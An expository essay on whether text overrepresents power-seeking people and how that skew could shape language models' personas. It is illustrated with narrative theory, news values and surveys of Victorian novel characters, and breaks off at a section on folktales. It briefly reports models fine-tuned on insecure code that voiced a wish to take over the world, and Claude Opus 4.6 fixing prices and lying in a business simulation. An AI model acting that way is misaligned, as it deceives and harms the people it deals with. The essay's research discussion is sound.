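# Overrepresentation of extremely ambitious people in written text, and its effect on language models

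## The argument that models inherit human moderation, and the objection from skewed text

Some researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, expect the models to inherit the mostly moderate way in which people pursue their goals. A language model gets nearly all its information about people from text, so this expectation depends on which people the text describes. Novels, histories, biographies and news reports give far more room to conquerors, schemers and heroes with a single obsession than to most of the people who lived alongside them. Historians have long had to correct for this imbalance, and language model researchers now face the same problem.

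### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given what came before. The pieces, known as tokens, are words or parts of words. After "The general studied the map and ordered his men to", a model might give "advance" a probability of 0.3 and "rest" a probability of 0.02. Training compares such guesses with the token that really comes next in the document, and adjusts the network so that this token would have received a little more probability. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

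$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. On average, $L$ is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. How often real generals let their men rest does not enter the formula.

Developers build an assistant in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, runs this procedure over books, web pages, news, forum threads and computer code. Roland and So (2026) note in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that the most popular datasets have included substantial collections of novels since the first GPT model. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any document a user starts, such as a recipe, a quarrel or a thriller. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a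 user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce the replies they prefer.

A base model can act as a rough version of an AI assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Askell and colleagues achieved this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations, in which the Assistant behaves helpfully, before the user's question. The model continued the transcript in the same way, so in that setting, at least, the Assistant is a character in a document.

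### The optimistic argument

A maximizer seeks the best attainable outcome on some measure, while a satisficer stops at an outcome that is good enough. A maximizer looking for a flat would visit every flat on the market, score each one and take the highest scorer. A satisficer would decide in advance on a rent, a distance from work and a kitchen with a window, and sign for the first flat that met all three.

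The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people really choose. Simon argued that people lack the information, time and ability to calculate that they would need to maximize, so they set an "aspiration level" and search until they find an option that meets it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not. However, a threshold does not by itself guarantee moderate conduct. A flat-hunter who wanted to be as certain as possible of getting an acceptable flat might bribe the letting agent or buy the building. Ordinary people are moderate partly because they also stop working on the problem.

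The optimistic argument about language models builds on this:

1. Most people, most of the time, satisfice. They pursue several aims at once and drop each of them when the result is good enough.
2. Text records what people do, say and think.
3. Pretraining fits a model to the patterns in text.
4. A model, and an assistant made from it, will therefore tend towards moderate conduct unless later training pushes it elsewhere.

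The conclusion that models inherit human moderation conflicts with an older view of AI. Scott Alexander recounts in *Janus' Simulators* that early AI safety theorists had no capable systems to examine, so they reasoned from imagined types. One type was an agent with a built-in goal, such as stopping global warming, that it pursues without further human intervention. They did not expect such an agent to be moderate by default.

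The four steps combine arguments from different writers, and Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* comes closest to making all of them. Their main point is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a program that did so and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of any human, and training pushes towards good imitation. They also answer an argument they trace to Krueger (2019), that "achieve X optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner that favors simpler rules may settle on the optimal version. They reply that the learner has to fit all its data, and a rule under which people act like people except in a few contexts, where they become perfect optimizers, is not simple. Even very thorough human effort, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from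 taking over the world to make sure of the result. They describe ordinary human planning as "not laboriously optimized, a bit lazy, pretty high quality", which is very nearly a description of Simon's satisficer.

This argument is good against the risk of human extinction but much weaker against smaller harms. Napoleon, for example, never controlled all of humanity, so a model that imitated him faithfully would pass Cohen and Hutter's test.

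Even Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless, grants in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that systems that learn by imitation are not ruthless by default, because the humans they imitate are not. He thinks the danger lies in systems that search for whatever actions best achieve a goal, and that only such systems can go far beyond human knowledge. One commenter objected that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, is already a growing share of language model training, so the two kinds of system are less distinct than Byrnes suggests.

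Byrnes also disagrees with Cohen and Hutter about why people are moderate. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes rejects the idea that humans are just not smart or reflective enough to be ruthless, and attributes their moderation mainly to what the post calls Approval Reward, a part of human motivation that drives much of our sociality, morality and self-image. The disagreement matters because an assistant that never tires may lose any moderation that comes from laziness, but could keep moderation that comes from wanting approval.

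Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a looser version of this argument. *On the Adolescence of Technology* quotes a January 2026 passage in which he disputes the assumption that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and reports that they inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations from pretraining. But this claim is about variety rather than moderation, and a vast range of human motivations could include ambition like Napoleon's.

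### The objection from selected lives

The objection is to step 2. Text does record people, but writers choose whom to write about, and they favour the extremely ambitious. A model trained on that text would then inherit the habits of an unusual group.

*AI learns language from skewed sources*, a *Guardian* essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer (2026), makes the point about selection most plainly. Schneier and Palmer are mainly concerned that models train on writing and miss nearly all ordinary talk, but they also describe historical cases in which readers mistook a selected record for a whole society. Norse sagas made the culture seem to consist mostly of Viking warriors, because poets rarely described the farming majority. Chivalric romances, with their kings and courts, hid the many medieval republics. Cicero wrote a tenth of all surviving Latin,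 and his work contains 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". Film and television scripts, which also go into training data, are skewed too, with police dramas making up a quarter of prime-time programming.

Schneier and Palmer measured no models, and write only that training on such a slice "may introduce similar distortions". Their remarks on anger also count against the theory that models simply copy their training text. People are crueller online than face to face, and online cruelty is recorded while spoken reconciliations are not. Yet chatbots flatter users instead of imitating this cruelty. Schneier and Palmer think the aggression still shapes the replies because the models stiffly avoid it, which is plausible but hard to check.

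A related complaint concerns the people who write. *The Soul of the Writer*, a LessWrong essay about GPT-4 and similar models, questions whether such models mirror the human soul, because loudmouths, self-aggrandizers and fanatics are overrepresented among writers. This selection differs from the one in the sagas, since writers can have different temperaments from the people they write about, as when a modest monk chronicles a conqueror. The discussion below is about the people depicted.

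A commenter replied to that essay that "the prior is not the gears," a point that applies to both kinds of selection. The prior is how common each sort of person is in the text, and the gears are the features of human thought that a model learns from it. Most chess players are much worse than Magnus Carlsen, but a model that learns to predict Carlsen's moves has what it needs for strong play, however rare such moves are in its data. Similarly, even a heavy surplus of warlords would not stop a model from learning what patient, contented people are like. But by the same reasoning, a model will also learn what warlords are like, even from a perfectly balanced library, so the reply is less comforting than it first looks. The model's behavior then depends on which of these people training and prompting lead it to imitate.

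### Predicting people and being like them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the early theorists of AI risk, disputes step 3 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He points out that predicting a person is a different task from being like that person, and often a harder one, because the predictor has to work out in advance the errors that the person simply makes. He compares the predictor to an actress who plays you so well that she makes exactly your mistakes, which doesn't imply that she is as error-prone as you are.

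The same holds for ambition. An actress can play a tyrant or a contented clerk without sharing the tyrant's ambition or the clerk's contentment. Yudkowsky's point therefore weakens both the optimistic argument and the objection, because both assume that a model will be like the characters it can portray.

Critics in the comments replied that the post establishes less than its title claims, because it shows that the training task is prediction but not what kind of system the training produces. One added in 2024 that the question was losing practical importance because developers now also train models on synthetic data and human feedback. Cohen and Hutter dispute a further claim, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, that a model able to simulate human planning contains a planner that will discover that controlling humans serves its ends. They answer that predicting people requires only the slightly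 lazy planning that humans do, and that a routine can work out a plan without carrying it out.

If anything connects the two tasks, it is the idea of a persona, a consistent set of traits that a model can take on when it writes as some speaker or character. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, gave an influential early account of this idea. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes its definition of a simulator as a model trained to predict its data, which would ideally continue any text as the training distribution would. The character such a model writes as then depends on how well each character fits the text so far and how common such characters were in the training data. A surplus of conquerors in that data would make the model more likely to write as one, and this should matter most when the text so far gives few clues about who is speaking.

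Marks and colleagues extend this to assistants. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves. To illustrate what a base model must represent, they use a story about ambition in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one.

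Their best evidence comes from training whose effects spread further than anyone intended. When researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that malicious people are among the people who would slip flaws into someone's code, so the training strengthens malice in general. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the internal feature of GPT-4o that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a type of character already present in the pretraining text.

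If that is right, it matters which traits occur together in the people whom text describes. If books mostly show tireless, capable people as power-hungry, training an assistant to be tireless and capable could also strengthen its desire for power. This is a conjecture, but researchers can test it by fine-tuning models on stories. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as "ambition, megalomania, paranoia, or resentment", which they consider good news because auditors know what to look for.

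It is less clear how much the Assistant takes from the other voices in the training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a blend of whatever voices happened to be there, with values inherited from them. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and compared their internal activity in each role with that of the default Assistant. The Assistant lay close to generalists, interpreters and reviewers. In two of the models it lay far from zealots and narcissists, as an optimist would hope, but fools and hoarders were equally far away, and in one model so were procrastinators, so the distance does not measure ambition. The main directions along which the roles differed were nearly identical in the one base model the team checked, which suggests that they come from pretraining, although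 the text for that check came from the post-trained version. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant's position among the roles.

### Two kinds of extremity, and three claims to test

Here, an extreme goal-driven agent is a person who pursues one large aim even when doing so badly harms their other aims or other people. Marie Curie is an example. She spent years in a poorly equipped shed, working through tonnes of ore to isolate a fraction of a gram of radium, and damaged her health. Napoleon, who marched more than half a million men towards Moscow and lost most of them, is another. The two have little in common apart from their intensity. Curie wanted to find something out, whereas Napoleon had a social dominance motive, the pursuit of wealth, power and prestige. A person can also have this motive without the intensity. David, with his lukewarm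 reference, wants to get ahead of Linda but makes little effort.

Too much text about people who persisted at hard work, like Marie Curie, would be a different problem from too much text about people who sought power, like Napoleon. Developers want an assistant that keeps at a hard task, but they would be alarmed by one that gathered power along the way. They can't tell which problem they have from a count of "ambitious" people that combines the two groups.

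The objection from skewed text also contains three separate claims, and each can be true while the next is false. The first is that extremely goal-driven people make up a larger share of the people in text than of the population. Testing this requires counting the people who appear in text and comparing the result with an estimate of the population. The comparison yields a selection weight, which is how many times more text such a person receives than an ordinary one.

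The second claim is that the model overestimates how much people such as shopkeepers and lieutenants scheme. Skewed text does not necessarily cause this, because it may also contain enough plain statements about ordinary life for a model to learn that most lieutenants do not plot against their generals, much as a reader of thrillers knows that most neighbours are not spies.

The third claim is that the model's own conduct is skewed. This is the claim that matters for safety, and it is the hardest to trace to books. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. The model may have learned this conduct from stories about tycoons, but it may just as easily have come from later training that rewarded results, or from the instruction to maximize profit.

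## Why writers select ambitious people, and what selection does to a predictor

Writers mostly select ambitious people as a side effect of other goals. They want an eventful plot, a front page that sells or an explanation of how a war began, and an ambitious person is often the most convenient subject. The selection weight results from many such choices, so it varies with who is writing and why.

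### Stories need something at stake

In the 1970s several psychologists tried to write down the rules people use to recognise and remember stories. They called these rules a story grammar, by analogy with sentence grammar. Mandler and Johnson (1977), in *Remembrance of things parsed*, proposed one for simple stories and argued that people use a mental outline like this to understand and recall stories. Stein (1978), in *How Children Understand Stories*, describes the grammar that Stein and Glenn developed. In their grammar, a story opens with a setting, followed by an episode in which something happens and a character forms a goal, acts on it, succeeds or fails, and reacts. Storytellers often leave out a step, but a complete episode needs a motive, an action aimed at a goal, and an outcome.

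These rules don't require a large goal. One of Stein's examples is Goldilocks, who wants some porridge and then somewhere to sit. Mandler and Johnson even allowed for a story with no goal, although *From Aristotle to Gabriel*, a survey of narrative theory, reports that Mandler considered such stories very rare. Story grammars can explain why characters have goals, but real people have goals too, so the grammars alone don't explain why extremely ambitious people are overrepresented in fiction.

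A character's goals do not fully explain why readers see a text as a story. In an experiment described in *Stories Are to Entertain* (Brewer and Lichtenstein, 1982), people read a coherent account of a man who sets out to drive home from the office and gets there. Most of them did not rate it as a story. In another text, which contains no goal-directed action, a tank of nerve gas explodes and the cloud rolls downhill towards a sleeping village. Most readers did call that text a story. Brewer and Lichtenstein conclude that readers look for suspense, surprise or curiosity. Suspense starts with an event that could have serious consequences for somebody.

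Writers can easily get serious consequences from ambition. A gas cloud threatens the village once, but a character with a large aim and few scruples can threaten it in every chapter. Difficulty matters too. *From Aristotle to Gabriel* summarises the work of the linguist Teun van Dijk, who listed difficult actions and an initial predicament among the things that make a narrative interesting. Satisficers provide little in the way of consequences or difficulty. When Simon's flat-hunter runs into trouble, the aspiration level drops, which ends both the search and the episode. A long book about looking for a flat needs someone who refuses to settle. But the need for difficulty favours persistence like Marie Curie's as much as an appetite for power like Napoleon's.

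Memory has a similar effect. Brewer and Lichtenstein showed people videotapes of someone carrying out a task, such as setting up a slide projector, and found that the viewers remembered the goal-directed actions better than the rest. A person who retells an event will therefore tend to leave out the aimless parts, which makes the people in it look more purposeful than they were.

Narrative theorists use the term "tellability" for whatever makes events worth recounting. *Tellability* (Baroni, 2014) traces the idea to the sociolinguists William Labov and Joshua Waletzky, who studied how people talk about their own experiences and noticed that narrators head off the response "so what?" The psychologist Jerome Bruner held that a story worth telling has to break with an expected script, and Marie-Laure Ryan argued that events make better stories when they could have gone in many directions. A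 plot against a king makes a good story by both standards.

There are exceptions. Harvey Sacks, another pioneer of the subject, showed that people make stories out of ordinary events, and couples question each other about uneventful days. Literary novelists often choose material that popular novelists would reject as too dull. The preference for striking events also has an upper limit, since people avoid stories that are too intimate or too frightening. But most talk about uneventful days is spoken, and models train on very little speech, as Schneier and Palmer complained. Tastes also change, and Kukkonen links the interest in aristocrats' exploits particularly to Western literature of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so a library's selection weight will depend partly on the age of its books.

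Writers select again when they decide how much space each character gets in a book. The critic Alex Woloch argues that one central character dominates a narrative while many minor characters compete for the remaining space. In *Computational Representations of Character Significance in Novels*, Mian, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) measure that space by adding six counts for each character: uses of their name, sentences they speak or write, phrases about their thoughts, phrases about their actions, sentences in which other characters discuss them, and the narrator's descriptions of them. Literary scholars on the team did this by hand for the 55 characters of *Pride and Prejudice* and the 168 of *Jane Eyre*. The team also gave the task to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which added a further selection by frequently leaving out minor characters.

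Elizabeth Bennet and Jane Eyre, the central characters of those two novels, have strong wills and no interest in conquest. A novel does give more of its text to its central character, but that character need not be extremely goal-driven.

### News and history favour the powerful

Journalists select more openly. In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge proposed a list of factors that turn a foreign event into news, including the involvement of elite people. Later researchers tested and revised the list. In *What is news?* (2016), Harcup and O'Neill checked 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014 against ten "news values" they had drawn up in 2001. Bad news was the most common, appearing in 442 stories, followed by surprise in 345. The "power elite" of powerful individuals and institutions appeared in 216 stories, or 30%. The share was 45% in the *Guardian* and 9% in the *Sun*.

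Harcup and O'Neill later made conflict a separate news value and widened "magnitude", which had meant large numbers or large effects, to include extreme behaviour. Both changes point towards ruthless people, but the main finding is about position. Editors cover a finance minister because of the office, even if the minister is timid. Ambition brings people this coverage only to the extent that it helps them into office, and many of the people in bad news are victims. Readers only partly share editors' preferences. In 2014, the British news story shared most on Facebook showed pictures of icicles, and only three of the 25 shared most on Facebook and Twitter concerned the power elite.

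Historians have argued about selection for much longer. In lectures in 1840, Thomas Carlyle said that the history of the world is the biography of great men. Herbert Spencer replied that a society has to produce a great man before he can change it. In the twentieth century, social historians turned from rulers to weavers, servants and peasants, and E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) became the best-known English example.

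This reply won over much of the profession, but it corrects the balance of text less than one might expect. Carlyle's claim was about causes, so a historian can reject it completely and still write about Napoleon, because Napoleon left letters and orders and his enemies wrote memoirs. Social historians also tend to describe people in bulk. One line in a table of grain prices or baptisms may cover ten thousand villagers, while a single marshal gets a biography. When ordinary people appear by name, it is often because something unusual put them on record. Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie could describe the shepherds of Montaillou, a medieval village in the Pyrenees, in detail because an inquisitor hunting for heretics had recorded their testimony.

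### How much a given weight distorts the text

Let $p$ be the share of people who are extreme goal-driven agents, and $w$ their selection weight. In a population of $N$ people, suppose writers spend $a$ words on the average ordinary person and $wa$ words on the average extreme one. The extreme people then receive $Npwa$ words and everyone else receives $N(1-p)a$. Dividing the words about extreme people by the total, $N$ and $a$ cancel, and their share of the text is

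$$s = \frac{pw}{pw + 1 - p}$$

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. If $p = 0.001$, or one person in a thousand, and $w = 300$, the share is $0.3 / 1.299$, or about 23%. Writers would reach a weight of 300 if they were 30 times as likely to write about an extreme person and gave that person ten times the space. With a weight of 30 the share would be about 3%, and with a weight of 1,000 it would be half. The share is just as sensitive to $p$, which depends on how "extreme" is defined. If one person in a hundred counted as extreme and the weight were still 300, the share would be 75%.

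Plenty of text about people involves no such selection. Nobody picks the authors of product reviews, or the customers in a support log, for their ambition. Suppose that only a fifth of the text about people is selected with a weight of 300, and that the rest mirrors the population. The overall share is then

$$0.2 \times 0.231 + 0.8 \times 0.001 \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7%. That is a fifth of the earlier figure but still 47 times the true one. A distortion of this kind, averaged over all text, is marginal skew.

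### Why context matters more than the average

A language model predicts what follows a particular passage, and the passage usually shows what kind of writing it comes from, so the model rarely has to predict the average of all text. For example, a text that begins "Order arrived two days late but the driver was friendly" is probably a customer review and is unlikely to go on to describe someone seizing power.

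Let $r$ be the number of times likelier a passage is in selected writing than in unselected writing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the text is of the selected kind is

$$\frac{0.2\,r}{0.2\,r + 0.8}$$

If the passage gives no other clue about who is in it, the expected share of extreme people is the average of 23.1% and 0.1%, weighted in that proportion.

| What the passage suggests | Chance that the text is selected | Expected share of extreme people |
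|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 20% | 4.7% |
| Twice as likely in unselected writing | 11% | 2.7% |
| 99 times as likely in unselected writing | 0.25% | 0.16% |
| 99 times as likely in selected writing | 96% | 22% |

When there is a clear sign that the writing is unselected, the expected share falls nearly to the true 0.1%. The distortion that remains once the genre and situation are known is called conditional skew, and here it is very small. So a corpus can have a large marginal skew while a good predictor trained on it still represents delivery drivers accurately. The 22% in the last row would be a bad estimate for real people, but it is a good estimate of what happens next in a thriller, which is what training rewards.

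A predictor needs clear cues to correct for selection. If a passage is only twice as likely to appear in unselected writing as in selected writing, the expected share of extremely ambitious people is still 27 times the true share. Short prompts with no names, dates or source often give no stronger evidence than this.

Rare situations are harder still. Almost everything written about a vizier alone with a sleeping king is a tale, a play or a chronicle of a murder. Because there is almost no unselected writing about the scene, a model cannot learn how most viziers behaved, however well it recognises the genre. Some of the surplus of ambitious people is probably accurate, since people who get within reach of a throne are probably more ambitious than average, but nobody can tell from the text how much.

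Cues can also mislead a model. An engineer may ask an AI system to deal with a real problem in words that resemble the opening of a novel, saying that the company is failing, a rival has a secret, and only the system has access to the files. Such passages are far more common in selected writing, and a model that correctly recognises this will expect the behaviour found in stories. Safety researchers who write dramatic test scenarios run the same risk.

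### What people leave unwritten

People seldom write down what everyone knows, so unselected writing doesn't mirror the population quite as the worked example assumed. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this by a rule of conversation, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The result is reporting bias, the gap between how often something is written about and how often it occurs.

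Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition*, measured reporting bias using word counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, although there must be roughly a hundred billion breaths for every murder. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". "Inhaled" was nearly six times as common as "exhaled", even though people do both equally often, so drama does not explain all of the bias.

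The remedy depends on the method used to extract information from the text. Gordon and Van Durme also looked at Knext, a program that extracts general claims about the world from what people write. Knext produced more claims about breathing (41,215) than about murder (16,890), which is a more sensible order. But it produced 31,168 claims about being late and only 14 about being on time, a far worse imbalance than in the raw counts.

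Text also contains indirect evidence of facts that writers rarely state. Hardly anyone writes that houses are bigger than people, but many people write about walking into a house, which implies it. Text can reveal norms of conduct in a similar way. Baroni reports the linguist Livia Polanyi's argument that anyone who describes the breaking of a norm has to give at least a minimal account of the norm. For example, a chronicler who calls a lieutenant's treachery shocking implies that lieutenants are usually loyal. A model that learned only from reports of treachery could therefore still learn that treachery is unusual, provided the writers sounded surprised.

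Early language models managed this only in part. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) were worse than older extraction methods at estimating how often actions occur, mainly because they overestimated very rare ones. When asked to complete a description of how something turned out, they gave the expected outcome but also sensational ones. Current assistants, which are much larger, can easily say whether people breathe or murder more often, but a direct question is the easiest case because it calls up text in which people state the obvious. A better test is to ask for a scene or a decision without mentioning frequency, and check what kinds of people appear in the response.

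### Authors are not their characters

Another reply to the objection from skewed text is that a conqueror in a book usually did not write it. A biographer or novelist chose each word and stopped when the chapter was good enough. A model trained on the chapter learns to predict that writer. On this view, most training text records people doing something ordinary, such as explaining, arguing or entertaining, whatever their subjects did.

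Narrative theory has terms for this. Seymour Chatman distinguished the real author, the implied author whom readers infer from the text, and the narrator, in a model that *From Aristotle to Gabriel* reproduces. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) sorts research on language models in a similar way, into work on a story's events, their presentation, the act of narrating, and the real circumstances in which the story is told. In a biography of Napoleon, his ambition belongs to the events, while the biographer's deadline is one of the circumstances in which the story is told.

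The reply is convincing when an assistant does the same job as an author. Someone who asks a chatbot about the retreat from Moscow wants an explanation, and the people who explain the retreat in the training data are teachers and historians. The reply also fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that the Assistant lies close to interpreters and reviewers.

It is weaker for dialogue and first-person narration, where a predictor has to infer what the character wants to predict the next word. Mian and colleagues' software had trouble separating the character's thoughts from the narrator's descriptions in *Jane Eyre*, which the heroine narrates, so they left first-person novels out of their larger study of 64 books. The transcript of an AI agent at work is similar, because the same "I" reports the next step and takes it.

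Some conquerors also write about their own conquests. Julius Caesar described the Gallic War in the third person, so his account of his own decisions reads like a detached historian's.

The way authors choose events may itself be the source of the problem. A thriller writer looks for the turn of events that will keep people reading and rejects the uneventful one. A model could learn this preference from authors without learning anything like Napoleon's motives. If it then had to choose an agent's next action, it might pick the dramatic one simply because such texts tend to continue that way. Researchers have done little to separate this effect from imitation of the characters. Liu and colleagues found that work on story generation seldom looks beyond the events and their presentation, and they recommend research into how pretraining affects the narratives that models produce.

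## Studies of fictional characters: what they want and how they are judged

Novelists can create drama with many kinds of character, so the need for drama does not determine what characters want or whether novelists approve of it. *Hierarchy in the Library* (Johnson, Carroll and colleagues, 2008), a study by two literary scholars and two psychologists, surveyed readers on both questions. It covered British novels from the long nineteenth century, roughly from Jane Austen to E. M. Forster. The replies suggest that ambition for power is common in these novels and that the novelists mostly condemn it.

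### The survey of British novels

The team chose 201 novels for their popularity at the time, their influence on other writers and their lasting reputation, and listed about ten characters from each. They then wrote to English departments around the world and to mailing lists about Victorian fiction. Each respondent picked one or more characters from the list and filled in an online questionnaire about each. In all, 519 scholars and students completed 1,470 questionnaires on 435 characters.

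In the questionnaire, respondents said how much each of twelve motives mattered to the character. They also rated the character's personality and their own feelings about the character, and marked the character as a protagonist, an antagonist, or a friend or associate of either.

To make the twelve motives easier to compare, the team used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. It produced five factors:

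- Social dominance combines the pursuit of wealth, power and prestige. Characters who scored high on it tended not to help people outside their family.
- Constructive effort combines seeking education or culture with building, creating or discovering something. Making friends and helping people outside the family also count towards it.
- Romance covers both flirtation and the search for a spouse.
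- Subsistence combines survival with routine work to earn a living.
- Nurture is mainly care for children and other relatives.

Factor scores are in standard deviations above or below the average for the characters in the survey. Antagonists averaged 0.88 on social dominance, while protagonists averaged −0.15. On constructive effort, the good characters (protagonists and their associates) averaged 0.26 and the bad ones −0.67.

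*Graphing Jane Austen* (Carroll, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) later split the results for the main characters by sex. The last four rows below give two of the personality ratings and two of the readers' reactions.

| | Male protagonists | Female protagonists | Male antagonists | Female antagonists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social dominance | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Constructive effort | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.64 | −0.50 |
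| Romance | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Subsistence | 0.34 | −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.46 |
| Nurture | −0.11 | 0.34 | −0.61 | −0.14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.52 | −1.13 | −1.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Readers' dislike | −0.37 | −0.47 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| Readers' interest | −0.15 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The protagonists have aims of their own, and they score well above the villains on constructive effort. The desire to build or learn and the desire to dominate also emerged as separate factors, which supports distinguishing people like Marie Curie from people like Napoleon. However, constructive effort fits Curie only loosely, because it includes making friends and helping strangers. Someone who worked alone for years on a single discovery would meet only some of its criteria.

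Male protagonists also have the highest score on subsistence, which is a little surprising if fiction has no room for ordinary work. But the factor combines survival with work, and the score does not show which of them raised it. A hero who spends most of a novel escaping from danger would score well on survival without doing any work. The questionnaire also asked how important a motive was to the character, and a novelist can make it clear that a man works for his living without describing much of the work.

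Conscientiousness, which covers planning, persistence and reliability, is higher in these novels' protagonists than in their antagonists. Male antagonists score well below average and female antagonists about average. These scores bear on the conjecture that training an assistant to be tireless could also make it power-hungry. Disagreeableness is the trait most clearly associated with the desire to dominate, so if a model learns about character from books like these, training that made it colder would be more likely to make it want power than training that made it more diligent. Nobody has tested this prediction on models using these novels.

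### Dominance as a fault

A text can present conduct as something to imitate (exemplary framing) or to avoid (cautionary framing). The survey recorded how readers felt about each character, which gives a rough measure of framing. Johnson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between a character's social dominance and readers' dislike, so dominance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in dislike (0.44² ≈ 0.19). That is a lot for a single motive, but readers may still dislike some characters for other reasons and like a few power-seekers.

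On this evidence, the typical nineteenth-century British novel treats the pursuit of wealth and rank much as a cautionary tale would. Training a model on such novels exposes it to a good deal of scheming, but also to narrators and other characters who disapprove of the schemers. Only training experiments can show whether that disapproval makes a model less likely to copy the schemers.

The survey's measure of disapproval is flawed because the same person assigned the character's role, rated the motives and reported the dislike. A reader who can't stand Mr Collins, the pompous clergyman of *Pride and Prejudice*, may therefore call him an antagonist and rate him as greedier than the text supports. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it would inflate the correlation between dominance and dislike. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since readers agree closely about the best-known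 characters, and 80 of the 81 people who rated Elizabeth Bennet called her a protagonist. Still, the size of the correlation is less certain than reporting it to two decimal places suggests.

The researchers also have a theory about why novels take this view, based on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's argument that hunter-gatherers are egalitarian and gang up on anyone who tries to dominate the group. They suggest that novels let readers take part in this vicariously, which may have helped people cooperate. The survey fits the theory, but Christian teaching about greed or the tastes of middle-class book buyers would explain the results just as well. For language models, the cause matters mainly for predicting whether other literatures show the same pattern. If the cause is evolutionary, the pattern should appear nearly everywhere, but if it is specific to Victorian society, there is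 no reason to expect it in other places or periods.

Carroll and colleagues expected readers to find all the main characters interesting, but male protagonists scored −0.15 on interest, below even the good minor male characters, while male and female antagonists both scored above average. The researchers suggest that the male protagonists lack charisma because they are so mild and so uninterested in power. Readers can therefore disapprove of a power-seeker and still want to read about one, which gives writers a reason to keep creating such characters.

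### What the scores can't show

The survey compares characters only with one another. If every person in these novels were twice as greedy as the real Victorians, the scores would be the same, because 0 would still mark the average character. The results therefore don't directly measure the selection weight of ambitious people. Carroll and colleagues doubt that classic novels are accurate in this respect. They think the novels heighten the conflict between dominance and cooperation to give it emotional force.

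A companion article, *Portrayal of personality in Victorian novels reflects modern research findings* (Johnson, Carroll and colleagues, 2011), compares the ratings of the same 435 characters with what psychologists have found about personality in real people. It concludes that the novels largely agree with modern research but give agreeableness more significance than it has in life. This finding concerns how traits and goals fit together, so it still does not show how many power-seekers the novels would contain if they matched real life. But it suggests that novels may divide people into the kind and the unkind more sharply than life does, and a model that relied on them might be too quick to suspect a brusque colleague of plotting.

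Respondents also chose whom to rate. They rated only about a fifth of the roughly 2,000 characters on the list, from 144 of the novels, though The Marginalian's *Graphing Jane Austen* (2012), a popular account of the team's book, describes readers rating 2,000. Elizabeth Bennet, Emma Woodhouse and Jane Eyre together received 223 questionnaires, or 15% of the total. These three do not dominate the results, because the team first averaged the ratings for each character. But the other 432 characters averaged fewer than three questionnaires each. Respondents probably also preferred characters they remembered well, which would favour vivid villains over a clerk who appears in one chapter.

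Each character counts once in the averages, whereas a language model learns from every sentence. Protagonists usually get much more of a novel than antagonists do, so their low dominance scores bring down the average across the text. The effect is small because antagonists score 0.88 above average and protagonists only 0.15 below it. A protagonist would need almost six times as much text as the antagonist for the two to cancel out, which is the case in some novels but not in many others.

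The sample is also limited to British novels from about one century that critics still admire. Most fiction is neither British nor Victorian, and much of it has no critical reputation.

### Folktales, school readers and films

*Probing Narrative Morals* (Mitran, Wu and Piper, 2025) covers a much wider range of countries, with 2,697 folktales from 55 of them, in English versions that average about 1,900 words. GPT-4o identified the main character of each tale and answered sixteen questions about the character's actions, such as whether they involved betraying someone or came from selfishness. It also rated how the tale portrays the character, from 1 (villain) to 5 (hero).

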